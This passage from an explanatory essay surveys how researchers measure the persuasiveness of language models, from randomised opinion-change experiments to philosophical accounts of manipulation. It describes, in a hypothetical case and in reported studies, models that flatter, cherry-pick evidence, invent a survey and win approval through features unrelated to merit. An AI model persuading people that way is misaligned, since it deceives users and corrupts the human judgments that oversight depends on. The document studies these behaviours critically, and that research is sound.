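# Measuring how persuasive language models are without exploiting human judges

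## What is measured, and how a judge can be exploited

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. They can converse on almost any subject and argue for a position. Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to measure how well they argue. The usual method, which comes from survey research, is to ask people for their opinion, have a model make its case, and then ask again. The results are hard to interpret because a person's rating can change for good reasons, for bad ones, or without any change in her opinion.

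Researchers in this field use the word "persuasion" broadly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the literature, defines it as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. The term covers rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. The review defines deception as manipulation through false beliefs. A study can therefore report a lot of persuasion without showing whether the arguments were good.

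### One measurement, step by step

Ruth, a hypothetical participant in a paid online survey, reads the statement "Towns should lower the speed limit on residential streets to 20 miles per hour." She rates her agreement at 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. She then exchanges messages for ten minutes with a model instructed to persuade her to support the policy. Afterward, she rates the same statement on the same scale and picks 60.

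The model is the persuader here and Ruth is the persuadee. She is also the judge, meaning the one whose answer or verdict is used to measure persuasion. The judge is often separate from the persuadee, and may be a rater who picks the better of two answers, a person who hears two opposing persuaders and names a winner, or a second model.

Ruth's 25 points are not yet a result. She might have drifted upwards anyway, after ten more minutes with the question on her mind. So researchers compare groups. If people who talked with the persuader end at 54 on average, and similar people who did not end at 44, the persuasive effect is 10 points, whatever Ruth herself did. Many studies use an active control: the comparison group also chats with a model, but about an unrelated subject, so that the mere experience of chatting cannot explain the difference. (How the groups are formed and the uncertainty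 calculated is a matter for the discussion of controlled experiments.)

Real studies look much like this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), persuadees answered three 0–100 questions about a British policy, talked by text for a median of 14 minutes, and answered again, while a control group chatted about something neutral and non-political. The models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did. Elite competitive debaters in the same role, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved it by 8.3 points more. The largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants, whose conversations averaged nine minutes. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published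 in April 2024 by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes an early version without conversation. People rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again.

### Opinion, belief, behaviour, and the tendency to try

Ruth's rating on the scale records her stated opinion. Her belief is what she actually thinks about speed limits, which nobody observes directly. Her behaviour is what she goes on to do, such as signing a petition or voting for a councillor who supports the change. Stated opinion looks like an unsafe proxy, at least for behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In one of their two experiments, conversation with a model raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. In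 the other, the versions of the persuader that moved attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 experimental conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, which is practically none.

A second distinction is between a model's capability, meaning how far it can move people, and its tendency (researchers often write "propensity"), meaning how often it tries to or which tactics it uses when it does. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only the tendency. One model acts as persuader, another plays a person who disagrees, and a third decides whether the persuader's latest message appears intended to shape the other's beliefs or actions. Failed attempts also count, on the reasoning that an attempt that fails on one listener may work on the next.

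How often a model uses manipulative tactics can diverge from how much it influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. Some persuaders were explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while others had a hidden goal but no such instructions. On public policy, the tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the first group's messages and 8.8 per cent of the second's, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. Neither the number of manipulative tactics in a transcript nor the measured effect on the person is therefore a good substitute for the other.

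A model can also shift people's opinions without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in Britain either talk aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or record their own views. The model shifted opinions in a pro-feminist direction even when it had no instruction to take a side.

### Three ways a high score can mislead

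Before Ruth's ten minutes with the model, the consent form had told her that the study was about how AI changes people's minds. The model began by calling her worry about journey times unusually perceptive. Its replies ran to 300 words each and never used the word "perhaps". It described a town where injuries fell by 40 per cent after the limit changed, but left out two similar towns where they did not fall. It cited a survey of 12,000 drivers that nobody had carried out. It also made a sound point, that a slower car needs less road to stop. Ruth moved from 35 to 60, but that change alone does not show which of these things persuaded her.

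Ruth's answer may have changed even though her opinion did not. She had read the consent form and could see which way the model was pushing, so she may have given the researchers the result she thought they wanted. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Anthropic raised this concern about its own early study, where some participants may have felt compelled to report a bigger shift to seem persuadable. An active control does not remove the problem, because people who have just chatted about an unrelated subject have no particular reason to guess that the researchers hope for a higher number on speed limits, while Ruth does.

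Following up months later can partly check whether opinions really changed. Five to ten months after comparing models with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed the persuadees and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They argue that an effect lasting months is hard to attribute to people saying what researchers want to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points. The other 11 could reflect real opinion changes that faded or politeness that wore off, and the follow-up alone cannot separate the two.

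Or her opinion did change, but because of the length, the confident tone or the compliment. Here it helps to imagine the same model with the opposite assignment, to defend the 30 mph limit. It could keep the compliment, the long replies and the certainty exactly as they were. It could not keep the point about stopping distances. This is roughly what it means to exploit a judge: to win agreement through features that would work equally well if the claim were false or the argument bad. (Stricter criteria exist, and they disagree about some cases.)

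It is less clear whether flattery in particular has this power. In the feminism experiment, Frantzi and colleagues found that nearly every conversation contained flattery or softened disagreement, and that this was not associated with opinion change, though it did affect how people experienced the conversation. Because almost everyone received it, an effect on opinion would have been hard to detect. The result is therefore evidence against flattery being the main cause of persuasion, but it doesn't show that flattery is harmless.

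The remaining possibility is that Ruth responded reasonably to bad evidence. The invented survey is a plain case of exploitation, since the model could just as easily have invented one with the opposite result. The town example is harder to judge. Injuries there really did fall in this story, which is a reason to favour the policy, but an opponent could have described the other two towns just as honestly. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

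Persuadees seem to have little defence against this. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the persuadee's sense that her partner had lied or made things up. Persuasiveness rose with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, accurate or not. Pressing a model for more claims also tends to make them less accurate. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

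The evidence conflicts on whether false claims themselves make a model more persuasive. Anthropic found that the most persuasive of its four prompts was the one that allowed the model to make things up. *Levers* found that a model told outright to fabricate was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary information prompt. The *Levers* comparison is cleaner because both prompts ask for information, and it suggests that false claims are mostly a by-product of making many claims. This makes little difference to Ruth, who still ends up believing in a survey that does not exist.

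### Known biases of judges

Researchers have catalogued several features that sway judges regardless of merit.

- Length: Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.
- Fluency: polished prose can cover for errors, and *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that a model judge which missed a factual mistake often preferred the flawed answer to one that was shorter or less grammatical.
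- Confidence: Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that an assertive tone distorts how many factual errors human raters perceive.
- Agreement with one's prior view: people are more receptive to information that fits what they already believe, a tendency that psychologists call confirmation bias.
- Order of presentation: *Style Over Substance* found that the order of two answers affects the verdicts of human and model judges alike, and in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of model judges in four languages, the answer in first place had an advantage in every one of them.

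These biases vary with the set-up. The human raters in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) showed no preference for length, since the answers they chose were on average as long as those they rejected. Most of this evidence also comes from people or models grading answers to questions. Whether the same features move a political opinion by the same amount still needs testing.

### Who needs to know the difference

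An estimate of the risk of mass influence can rightly include the effects of exploitation, because an exploited voter and a convinced voter may well cast the same vote. The estimate would mislead if it counted changed answers that reflect no change of opinion, or changed opinions that never affect behaviour. A model's tendency to persuade also matters, since a highly capable persuader that refuses to argue for extremist causes poses a different risk from one that complies. How a model persuades still affects the choice of remedy. If audiences cannot screen out false claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues conclude in their study of expert persuaders, the job falls to the people who build and deploy the models.

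Developers who train models on human approval have a different problem, because the model learns to produce whatever wins approval. They often train a reward model, which predicts a judge's verdict, and then use its scores to select another model's outputs or to train that model. The reward model can pick up the judge's biases and amplify them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared people's preferences with those of reward models and of language models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The language-model judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. A rise in approval after such training therefore does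 not show that the answers got better. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, and assertiveness distorts raters' view of errors.

The distinction probably matters most to those who rely on human judges to check a model's work, such as a reviewer deciding whether a model's answer to a technical question is right. The reviewer usually also sees the model's argument for its answer, which can be misleading. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Participants who saw a wrong answer with an explanation answered correctly only 17.2 per cent of the time. In a small test with 28 people, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's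 explanations raised participants' confidence in predicting its behaviour from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who checked claims using explanations or retrieved passages remained over-confident in the judgments they got wrong.

Unlike political questions, the questions a reviewer checks often have a right answer. Researchers can therefore measure a persuader's truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive it is when arguing for the true answer than for a false one. A reviewer needs that gap to be wide. If a model becomes as good at arguing for false answers as for true ones, its overall persuasiveness goes up, but the reviewer's verdict no longer indicates which answer is true.

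## Arguments about where persuasion ends and exploitation begins

Most people would say that the invented survey exploited Ruth and that the point about stopping distances did not. They would disagree about whether citing the one town whose injuries fell was exploitative. Philosophers have debated for decades whether cases like that count as manipulation, and researchers who study language models have drawn their definitions from that debate.

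### Definitions by the means used

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation much as Jones and Bergen do, but specify the means each uses, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Rational persuasion gives someone relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases and heuristics, the shortcuts people use to make decisions. To count as manipulation, it must also be likely to damage the quality or independence of the person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues build on these definitions, adding that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

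These definitions concern the process of persuasion rather than its outcome. A model might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and she might go on to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation can also leave a person better off. So a researcher cannot tell how a model persuaded someone by checking whether the result was good.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that secrecy is essential to manipulation, which they define as intentional influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Rational persuasion is open by comparison, and so is coercion, since a threat only works if its target knows about it. Susser and colleagues also observe that people who later discover the manipulation feel played and realise that they did not understand their own motives at the time.

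Scholars disagree about whether people always lose autonomy when they are manipulated. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be fully autonomous and still be the target of manipulation, and that researchers need to test for a loss of autonomy instead of assuming it. The last condition in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition also needs to be tested, because showing that a model exploited a bias does not show that it damaged anyone's decision-making.

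### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, groups most theories of manipulation under three ideas and gives counterexamples to each.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Subliminal advertising would fit the definition if it worked the way people imagine, but someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal. A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. A graphic warning about smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, yet it is not obviously manipulative.

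The hidden-influence account is similar. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a counterexample to it, since the parent knows exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping or temptation is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is hard to believe of the teenager, who isn't trying to hide anything.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. Peer pressure is hard to explain on this view, because friends who tell a boy that they will think less of him if he doesn't smoke may be telling the truth.

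The pressure account fits the case of the boy's friends. It treats manipulation as pressure that falls between rational persuasion and coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. But a manipulator who only misdirects someone's attention applies no pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

In experiments like Ruth's, pressure probably matters least, because a model has little leverage over a stranger after ten minutes. It may matter more with a companion chatbot that says it depends on its user. The invented survey is trickery, and the compliment is hidden influence if it worked on Ruth without her noticing.

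Joining the accounts with an "or" covers more cases but does not explain what those cases have in common. Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for it. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that acts resemble clear cases of manipulation to different degrees, with no sharp boundary.

Language models raise a further problem because many of these definitions require an intention. Suppose an algorithm tries many versions of a message and keeps whichever wins the most votes for a candidate. It could easily settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk has proposed defining manipulation as influencing someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to her. That definition could fit the algorithm even if it has no intentions. The idea of exploiting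 a judge also avoids the question of intention, because whether a feature would work equally well for a false claim depends on the message and the judge.

### Good reasons used as levers

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and cares about reasons only as "causal levers". Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that a manipulator can use good reasons this way too.

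In one of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months' time. To prepare, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that are easy to check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She reasoned well throughout and had good grounds for trusting him, but Gorin holds that he still manipulated her, and that she would be right to think so if she later read his journal. In another case, a candidate who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for whatever other policies the polls favour. She wins, then pushes through climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons to support them.

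One could answer that these people were manipulative but their arguments were not. The cases matter for measurement whether or not that is right, because a model trained to win approval will use sound arguments wherever they win approval. A judge who finds the model reliable on questions she can check may then trust it on questions she can't, where nothing in its training favoured sound arguments over ones that merely persuade.

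### A judge without biases

Most of these accounts define exploitation by a weakness in the person persuaded or dishonesty in the persuader. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed mathematically in *Bayesian Persuasion* that persuasion can succeed without either.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a courtroom judge who wants just verdicts. The judge minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (at exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and is assumed to convict). Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness. He must then report the full result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that he designed it to get convictions.

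Take 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that errs in a carefully chosen way. Let it incriminate every guilty defendant and also a fraction *x* of the innocent ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty:

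P(guilty | incriminated) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7*x* to be no more than 0.3. So *x* can be as high as 3/7. At that value the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts 60 people out of 100, knowing that half of them are innocent.

No other design would get more convictions. Over many cases, a rational judge's revised probabilities must average 0.3, the probability she started with. She convicts only when her revised probability is at least 0.5, so she can convict in at most 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 60 per cent, of cases. A stricter standard of proof would limit the prosecutor further. If the judge required a probability of 0.9, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases.

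The prosecutor's evidence does not make the judge more accurate. If she acquits everyone without an investigation, she is right in 70 of 100 cases. With the investigation, she convicts 60 people, 30 of them correctly, and correctly acquits the other 40, so she is still right in 70. She has no biases, and nobody lied to her. The prosecutor influenced her verdicts only by choosing what evidence would be produced.

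This may not fully carry over to a chat with a language model. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) defends the assumption of honest reporting in the courtroom on the grounds that a prosecutor will willingly share damaging evidence and American law requires him to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Ruth's persuader had no such duty and left out the two inconvenient towns. A rational judge who knew that a persuader could hide results would discount what he showed her. Ruth did not know that anything was missing, so she had no particular reason to discount the town she heard about.

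The example also depends on the judge having to give a yes-or-no verdict. If she rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 instead, 60 defendants would get a 50 and 40 would get a 0, so the average would still be 30, her starting estimate. Choosing the evidence can therefore win extra votes or signatures from fully rational people without raising their average rating over many such cases. If a model does raise average ratings over many claims, and as many of those claims are true as its listeners expected, it must be relying on their biases or on their ignorance of how it picks its evidence.

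### The case against a neutral line

The opposing view is that nobody can draw this line neutrally, because manipulators use things that people are often right to respond to. Emotion is the usual example. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes how emotional framing can influence judgments through peripheral cues instead of the merits of an argument. But El-Sayed and colleagues themselves hold that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule persuades by asking others to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and few people would call that manipulation.

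El-Sayed and colleagues note that trust in a speaker makes people more receptive to rational arguments, but also easier to manipulate. For someone who cannot check a claim, trust in its source may be the best available reason to believe it. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise while shaming the client about his body.

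A natural reply is that an emotion is a good reason when it fits the situation. Suppose the model's argument to Ruth had included the case of a child hit by a car on a street like hers. Her alarm fits if traffic at 30 mph is dangerous enough, but that is part of what she and the model disagree about. I think the main difficulty is that a researcher would have to take a side on speed limits to judge whether her alarm is warranted.

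When a question has a known answer, a researcher can settle whether a model persuaded or exploited a judge, but on most political questions she would only be applying her own politics.

Framing raises the same difficulty. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told the same operation has a 10 per cent fatality rate. A surgeon has to mention one figure first, so some writers conclude that deliberately choosing the more helpful frame is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a man on a crowded train cannot help bumping into people, but still does wrong if he uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door. This objection applies well to a surgeon who picks a frame on purpose, but less well to a model whose training happened to favour one.

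The objection probably rules out a definition that sorts every case without taking sides, but measurement can still be useful. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests naming the specific feature of an influence that people object to, then asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Researchers can often vary such a feature or check for its effects.

### Five tests and what they miss

**Changing irrelevant features.** The researcher keeps the argument fixed and changes features that should not matter, such as flattery or wording. If the effect shrinks or vanishes, those features caused at least part of it. Gorin describes a doctor who wants a 90-year-old patient to stop demanding a treatment. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, and she decides against it. Had he said that 90 per cent survive, she would have kept demanding it. The test works best in cases like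 this, where nobody disputes that the two statements carry the same information. It works less well for a confident tone, which is informative if the speaker is usually right when she sounds sure, but not if she is faking it. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which features are irrelevant. The test also cannot detect selective use of evidence, because the prosecutor could write his report in plain prose and get the same verdicts.

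**Comparing true and false claims.** A persuader that relies on merit should do better when arguing for the truth, and the truth advantage measures how much better it does. Researchers can measure this only where they know the answer. Even then, judges can make many errors despite a wide gap. The prosecutor gets convictions for 100 per cent of guilty defendants and 43 per cent of innocent ones, a gap of 57 points, but half the people convicted are innocent. The man who spent two months preparing his lie would have had a perfect record until he told it. A gap may also reflect what the judge already knew more than the quality of the arguments.

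**Rebuttal and time.** Agreement that rests on a trick should weaken when an opponent exposes the trick or when the charm wears off. The prosecutor does badly on this test because his judge convicts at a probability of exactly 0.5, so the slightest new evidence of innocence would change her mind. But such evidence could also turn up by chance when the defendant is guilty, and she would acquit him too. The test therefore measures how fragile a conclusion is, not whether it should be abandoned. The result also depends on the opponent, since a skilled one can talk people out of a true belief and a poor one may fail to discredit an invented survey. Durability is better evidence that an opinion changed than of how it changed, because people forget good arguments and a false belief that nobody corrects can last for years.

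**Endorsement after disclosure.** This test follows from what Susser and colleagues say about feeling played. The researcher tells the persuadee how the persuader produced its message and asks whether she stands by her new opinion. If Ruth learns about the invented survey and the two missing towns and goes back to 35, then by this test the model exploited her. The test can detect Gorin's patient liar, whose victim would object on reading his journal even though every argument in it was sound. It misses the prosecutor, because his judge knew everything from the start and convicted anyway. People's answers after disclosure are not fully reliable either. Some will defend a new opinion with reasons they thought of afterwards. Others may drop a well-founded one out of annoyance, or because they guess the researcher expects them to.

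**Comparison with informed deliberation.** This standard is what people conclude after reading balanced material, discussing it with others who disagree and questioning experts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares models' influence with the opinion changes such exercises produce. The approach is attractive for political questions because it needs neither a known answer nor a list of irrelevant features. But the paper cautions that similar results do not show that a model changes opinions in the same way as deliberation, since it could in principle flatter people into the view they would have reached by deliberating. The standard also depends on the quality of the material the deliberators receive. In the prosecutor example, a panel that saw all the evidence would convict 30 of the 100 defendants instead of 60, but the comparison would expose the prosecutor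 only if he had not prepared the panel's briefing.

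## Controlled experiments on opinion change

All five tests need a trustworthy measure of how much a persuader changed people's opinions. Researchers get one from randomised experiments, in which chance alone decides who talks with the persuader. The meaning of a result such as "10 points" depends on which issues the researchers choose, what the control group does and who drops out.

### The experiment, step by step

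Researchers first choose the issues. A persuader has almost no room to raise agreement with a statement that people already rate at 95, so for the first part of *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten statements from opinion polls that showed moderate support for them. Ten issues could still be unrepresentative, so they later added 697 statements. They gathered topics from the website of the polling company YouGov, had GPT-4o write statements, half of them leaning liberal and half conservative, and removed unclear or unsuitable ones by hand.

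Each participant then gets one issue at random and gives a first rating. In *Levers*, participants rated three statements about the issue, so the result depended less on the wording of any one statement. They also explained their view in a text box.

Random assignment is needed because nobody can observe both of Ruth's possible second ratings, the one she gives after talking with the persuader and the one she would have given after a chat about gardening. If many people are divided into two groups at random, the groups will be similar in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including things nobody measured. The control group's average rating is therefore roughly what the treated group's would have been without the persuader. *Levers* also randomized which model a person talked with, which of eight persuasive strategies the model's instructions described, and whether the model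 received information about the person, so one experiment could measure the effect of each.

Participants then have the conversation. In *Levers*, they could exchange up to ten turns with the model, or stop after two without losing their fee. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was a person or a machine. The active control in that study was a chat with GPT-4o. Immediately after the conversation, everyone rates the same statements again.

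People who drop out between assignment and the second rating can bias the comparison. If a pushy model drove away everyone who disliked its argument, those who stayed would look more persuaded than the full group was. In *Levers*, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out at this stage, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their minds, and the main results held.

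### From ratings to an effect

Suppose the treated group's average rises from 50 to 62, while the control group's rises from 50 to 52. The control group's change shows that 2 of the treated group's 12 points would have occurred without the treatment, so the persuasive effect is 10 points.

Researchers usually calculate it with a regression, which finds the equation that best fits everyone's ratings:

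second rating = *a* + *b* × treated + *c* × first rating + error

Here "treated" is 1 for someone who talked with the persuader and 0 for someone in the control group. The estimated effect, *b*, is how much higher treated people's second ratings are, on average, than those of control people who gave the same first rating. *c* describes how closely second ratings follow first ones.

When both groups start at 50, *b* is simply 62 − 52 = 10. Chance rarely balances the groups so neatly. Suppose the treated group had happened to start at 52, and *c* is 0.8. The regression then takes off 0.8 points for each point of head start:

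*b* = (62 − 52) − 0.8 × (52 − 50) = 8.4

Comparing the two groups' changes directly would subtract all of one group's initial lead and give an estimate of 8. This subtracts slightly too much, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them.

*Levers* uses this regression. The 2026 comparison adds terms for the issue, the number of conversations a persuadee has already had, and each persuader and persuadee. The persuader terms matter because 19 professional canvassers held 975 of the conversations. Treating these as 975 independent tests of canvassing would exaggerate how much the researchers had learned about canvassers in general.

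### Telling two persuaders apart

It takes few people to show that a good persuader has some effect, but many to show that one persuader is better than another. Suppose the true difference between two persuaders is 2 points. Ratings vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 30, and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.8. First ratings then account for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in second ratings. The remaining variance is 0.36 × 30² = 324, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 18. The number of people needed in each group is

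*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 324 / 2² ≈ 1,270

The 1.96 comes from the convention of accepting a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference between equally good persuaders. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Without first ratings, the researchers would need about 3,530 people per group. To detect a 10-point effect against a control group, they would need only about 50 per group. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a 1-point difference takes about 5,080 people per group. A study with a few hundred participants can therefore establish that a model persuades, but if it finds no difference between a model and a human, it has usually ruled out only a large difference.

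### Short written arguments

For a 2024 study, Anthropic chose 28 topics on which it expected few people to have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. For each of the 56 claims, three participants wrote an argument, and the most persuasive writer stood to win a bonus. Five Claude models also wrote arguments for the same claims, using four prompts. Three people judged each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings. In all, 3,832 people took part.

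Human writers scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Among both the smaller and the larger models, each new generation scored higher than the one before.

The study's design implies about 500 ratings of human arguments and 670 of Claude 3 Opus's. With the spread assumed above, samples of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more on a 0–100 scale. The rating scale was also coarse, since one step on a scale from 1 to 7 equals almost 17 points out of 100, and most participants moved by one step or not at all. The reported score for each model averages over all four prompts, whereas someone who wanted to persuade people would use the most persuasive one.

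In Anthropic's unusual control condition, people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings barely moved, which shows that they did not simply go along with whatever they read. But people have little reason to reconsider the freezing point of water, so this control cannot measure how far their opinions on space exploration would have drifted without an argument. That drift should be similar for human and model arguments, so the scores can still be used to compare the two, but they are less useful as measures of how much either kind of argument persuades.

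### Conversations on a large scale

*Levers*, published in *Science* in December 2025, had enough participants to detect much smaller differences. Its three experiments ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025 and tested 19 models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, on average across the conditions, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points more than the control condition did.

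Conversations changed participants' opinions more than written messages did. Participants who read a 200-word message moved by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Those who talked with the same models moved 2.9 and 3.6 points more, respectively. Conversations also took longer and contained more text than the messages, so this comparison does not show that the interaction itself caused the larger shift.

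Larger models persuaded somewhat better. Across all models, ten times as much computing power in training went with an extra 1.6 points. But size did not determine the ranking at the top:

| Model | Effect against control, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o. *How do AI models persuade?* (2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, stresses the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. These versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the later version after its initial training on text.

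The large sample made it possible to detect the small effect of personalisation. Giving models information about the person they were talking to, or training them to use it, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). By the calculation above, a single experiment would need roughly 27,000 people per group to detect an effect that small reliably. Results from earlier studies conflicted on whether personalisation works, and many of those studies were probably too small to detect an effect of this size.

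Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be if someone combined the best model, instructions, training and personalisation. They trained a statistical model on part of the data to predict which conditions would persuade best, then used it to choose 500 conversations from data it had not seen. They did this because some conditions would have scored highest by luck. The chosen conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points. Among people who had initially disagreed with the statement, the estimate was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2 for the average condition.

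### Voters in three countries

Unlike Anthropic, which had avoided subjects on which people have firm opinions, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied some of the most firmly held opinions in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. *Nature* published the paper in the month that *Levers* came out. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 presidential election in the United States or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They ran these experiments during the election campaigns. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds.

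The models moved voters' preferences between the candidates, and Lin and colleagues describe the shifts as larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025) reports that supporters of both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris moved towards the opposing candidate when a model argued for that candidate.

The comparison with advertising is only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned the same voters to watch an advertisement or talk with a model. Unlike viewers of an advertisement, the participants had also agreed to spend several rounds discussing a candidate, and they knew the model would try to persuade them. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the paper, it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

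Even so, the results suggest that models can change people's minds on subjects they have already thought about, since nearly all Americans had presumably heard arguments about Trump and Harris by the last months of the 2024 campaign.

### Models against trained human persuaders

*Levers* had no human persuaders, so it could not show whether a person with the same task would have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues designed the 2026 comparison to answer that question and to give the humans a good chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. Three of their four experiments measured opinions on ten British policies. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in *Levers*.

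The human persuaders came from four groups. The least experienced were 132 members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They earned £12 an hour, and the most persuasive tenth received another £10.

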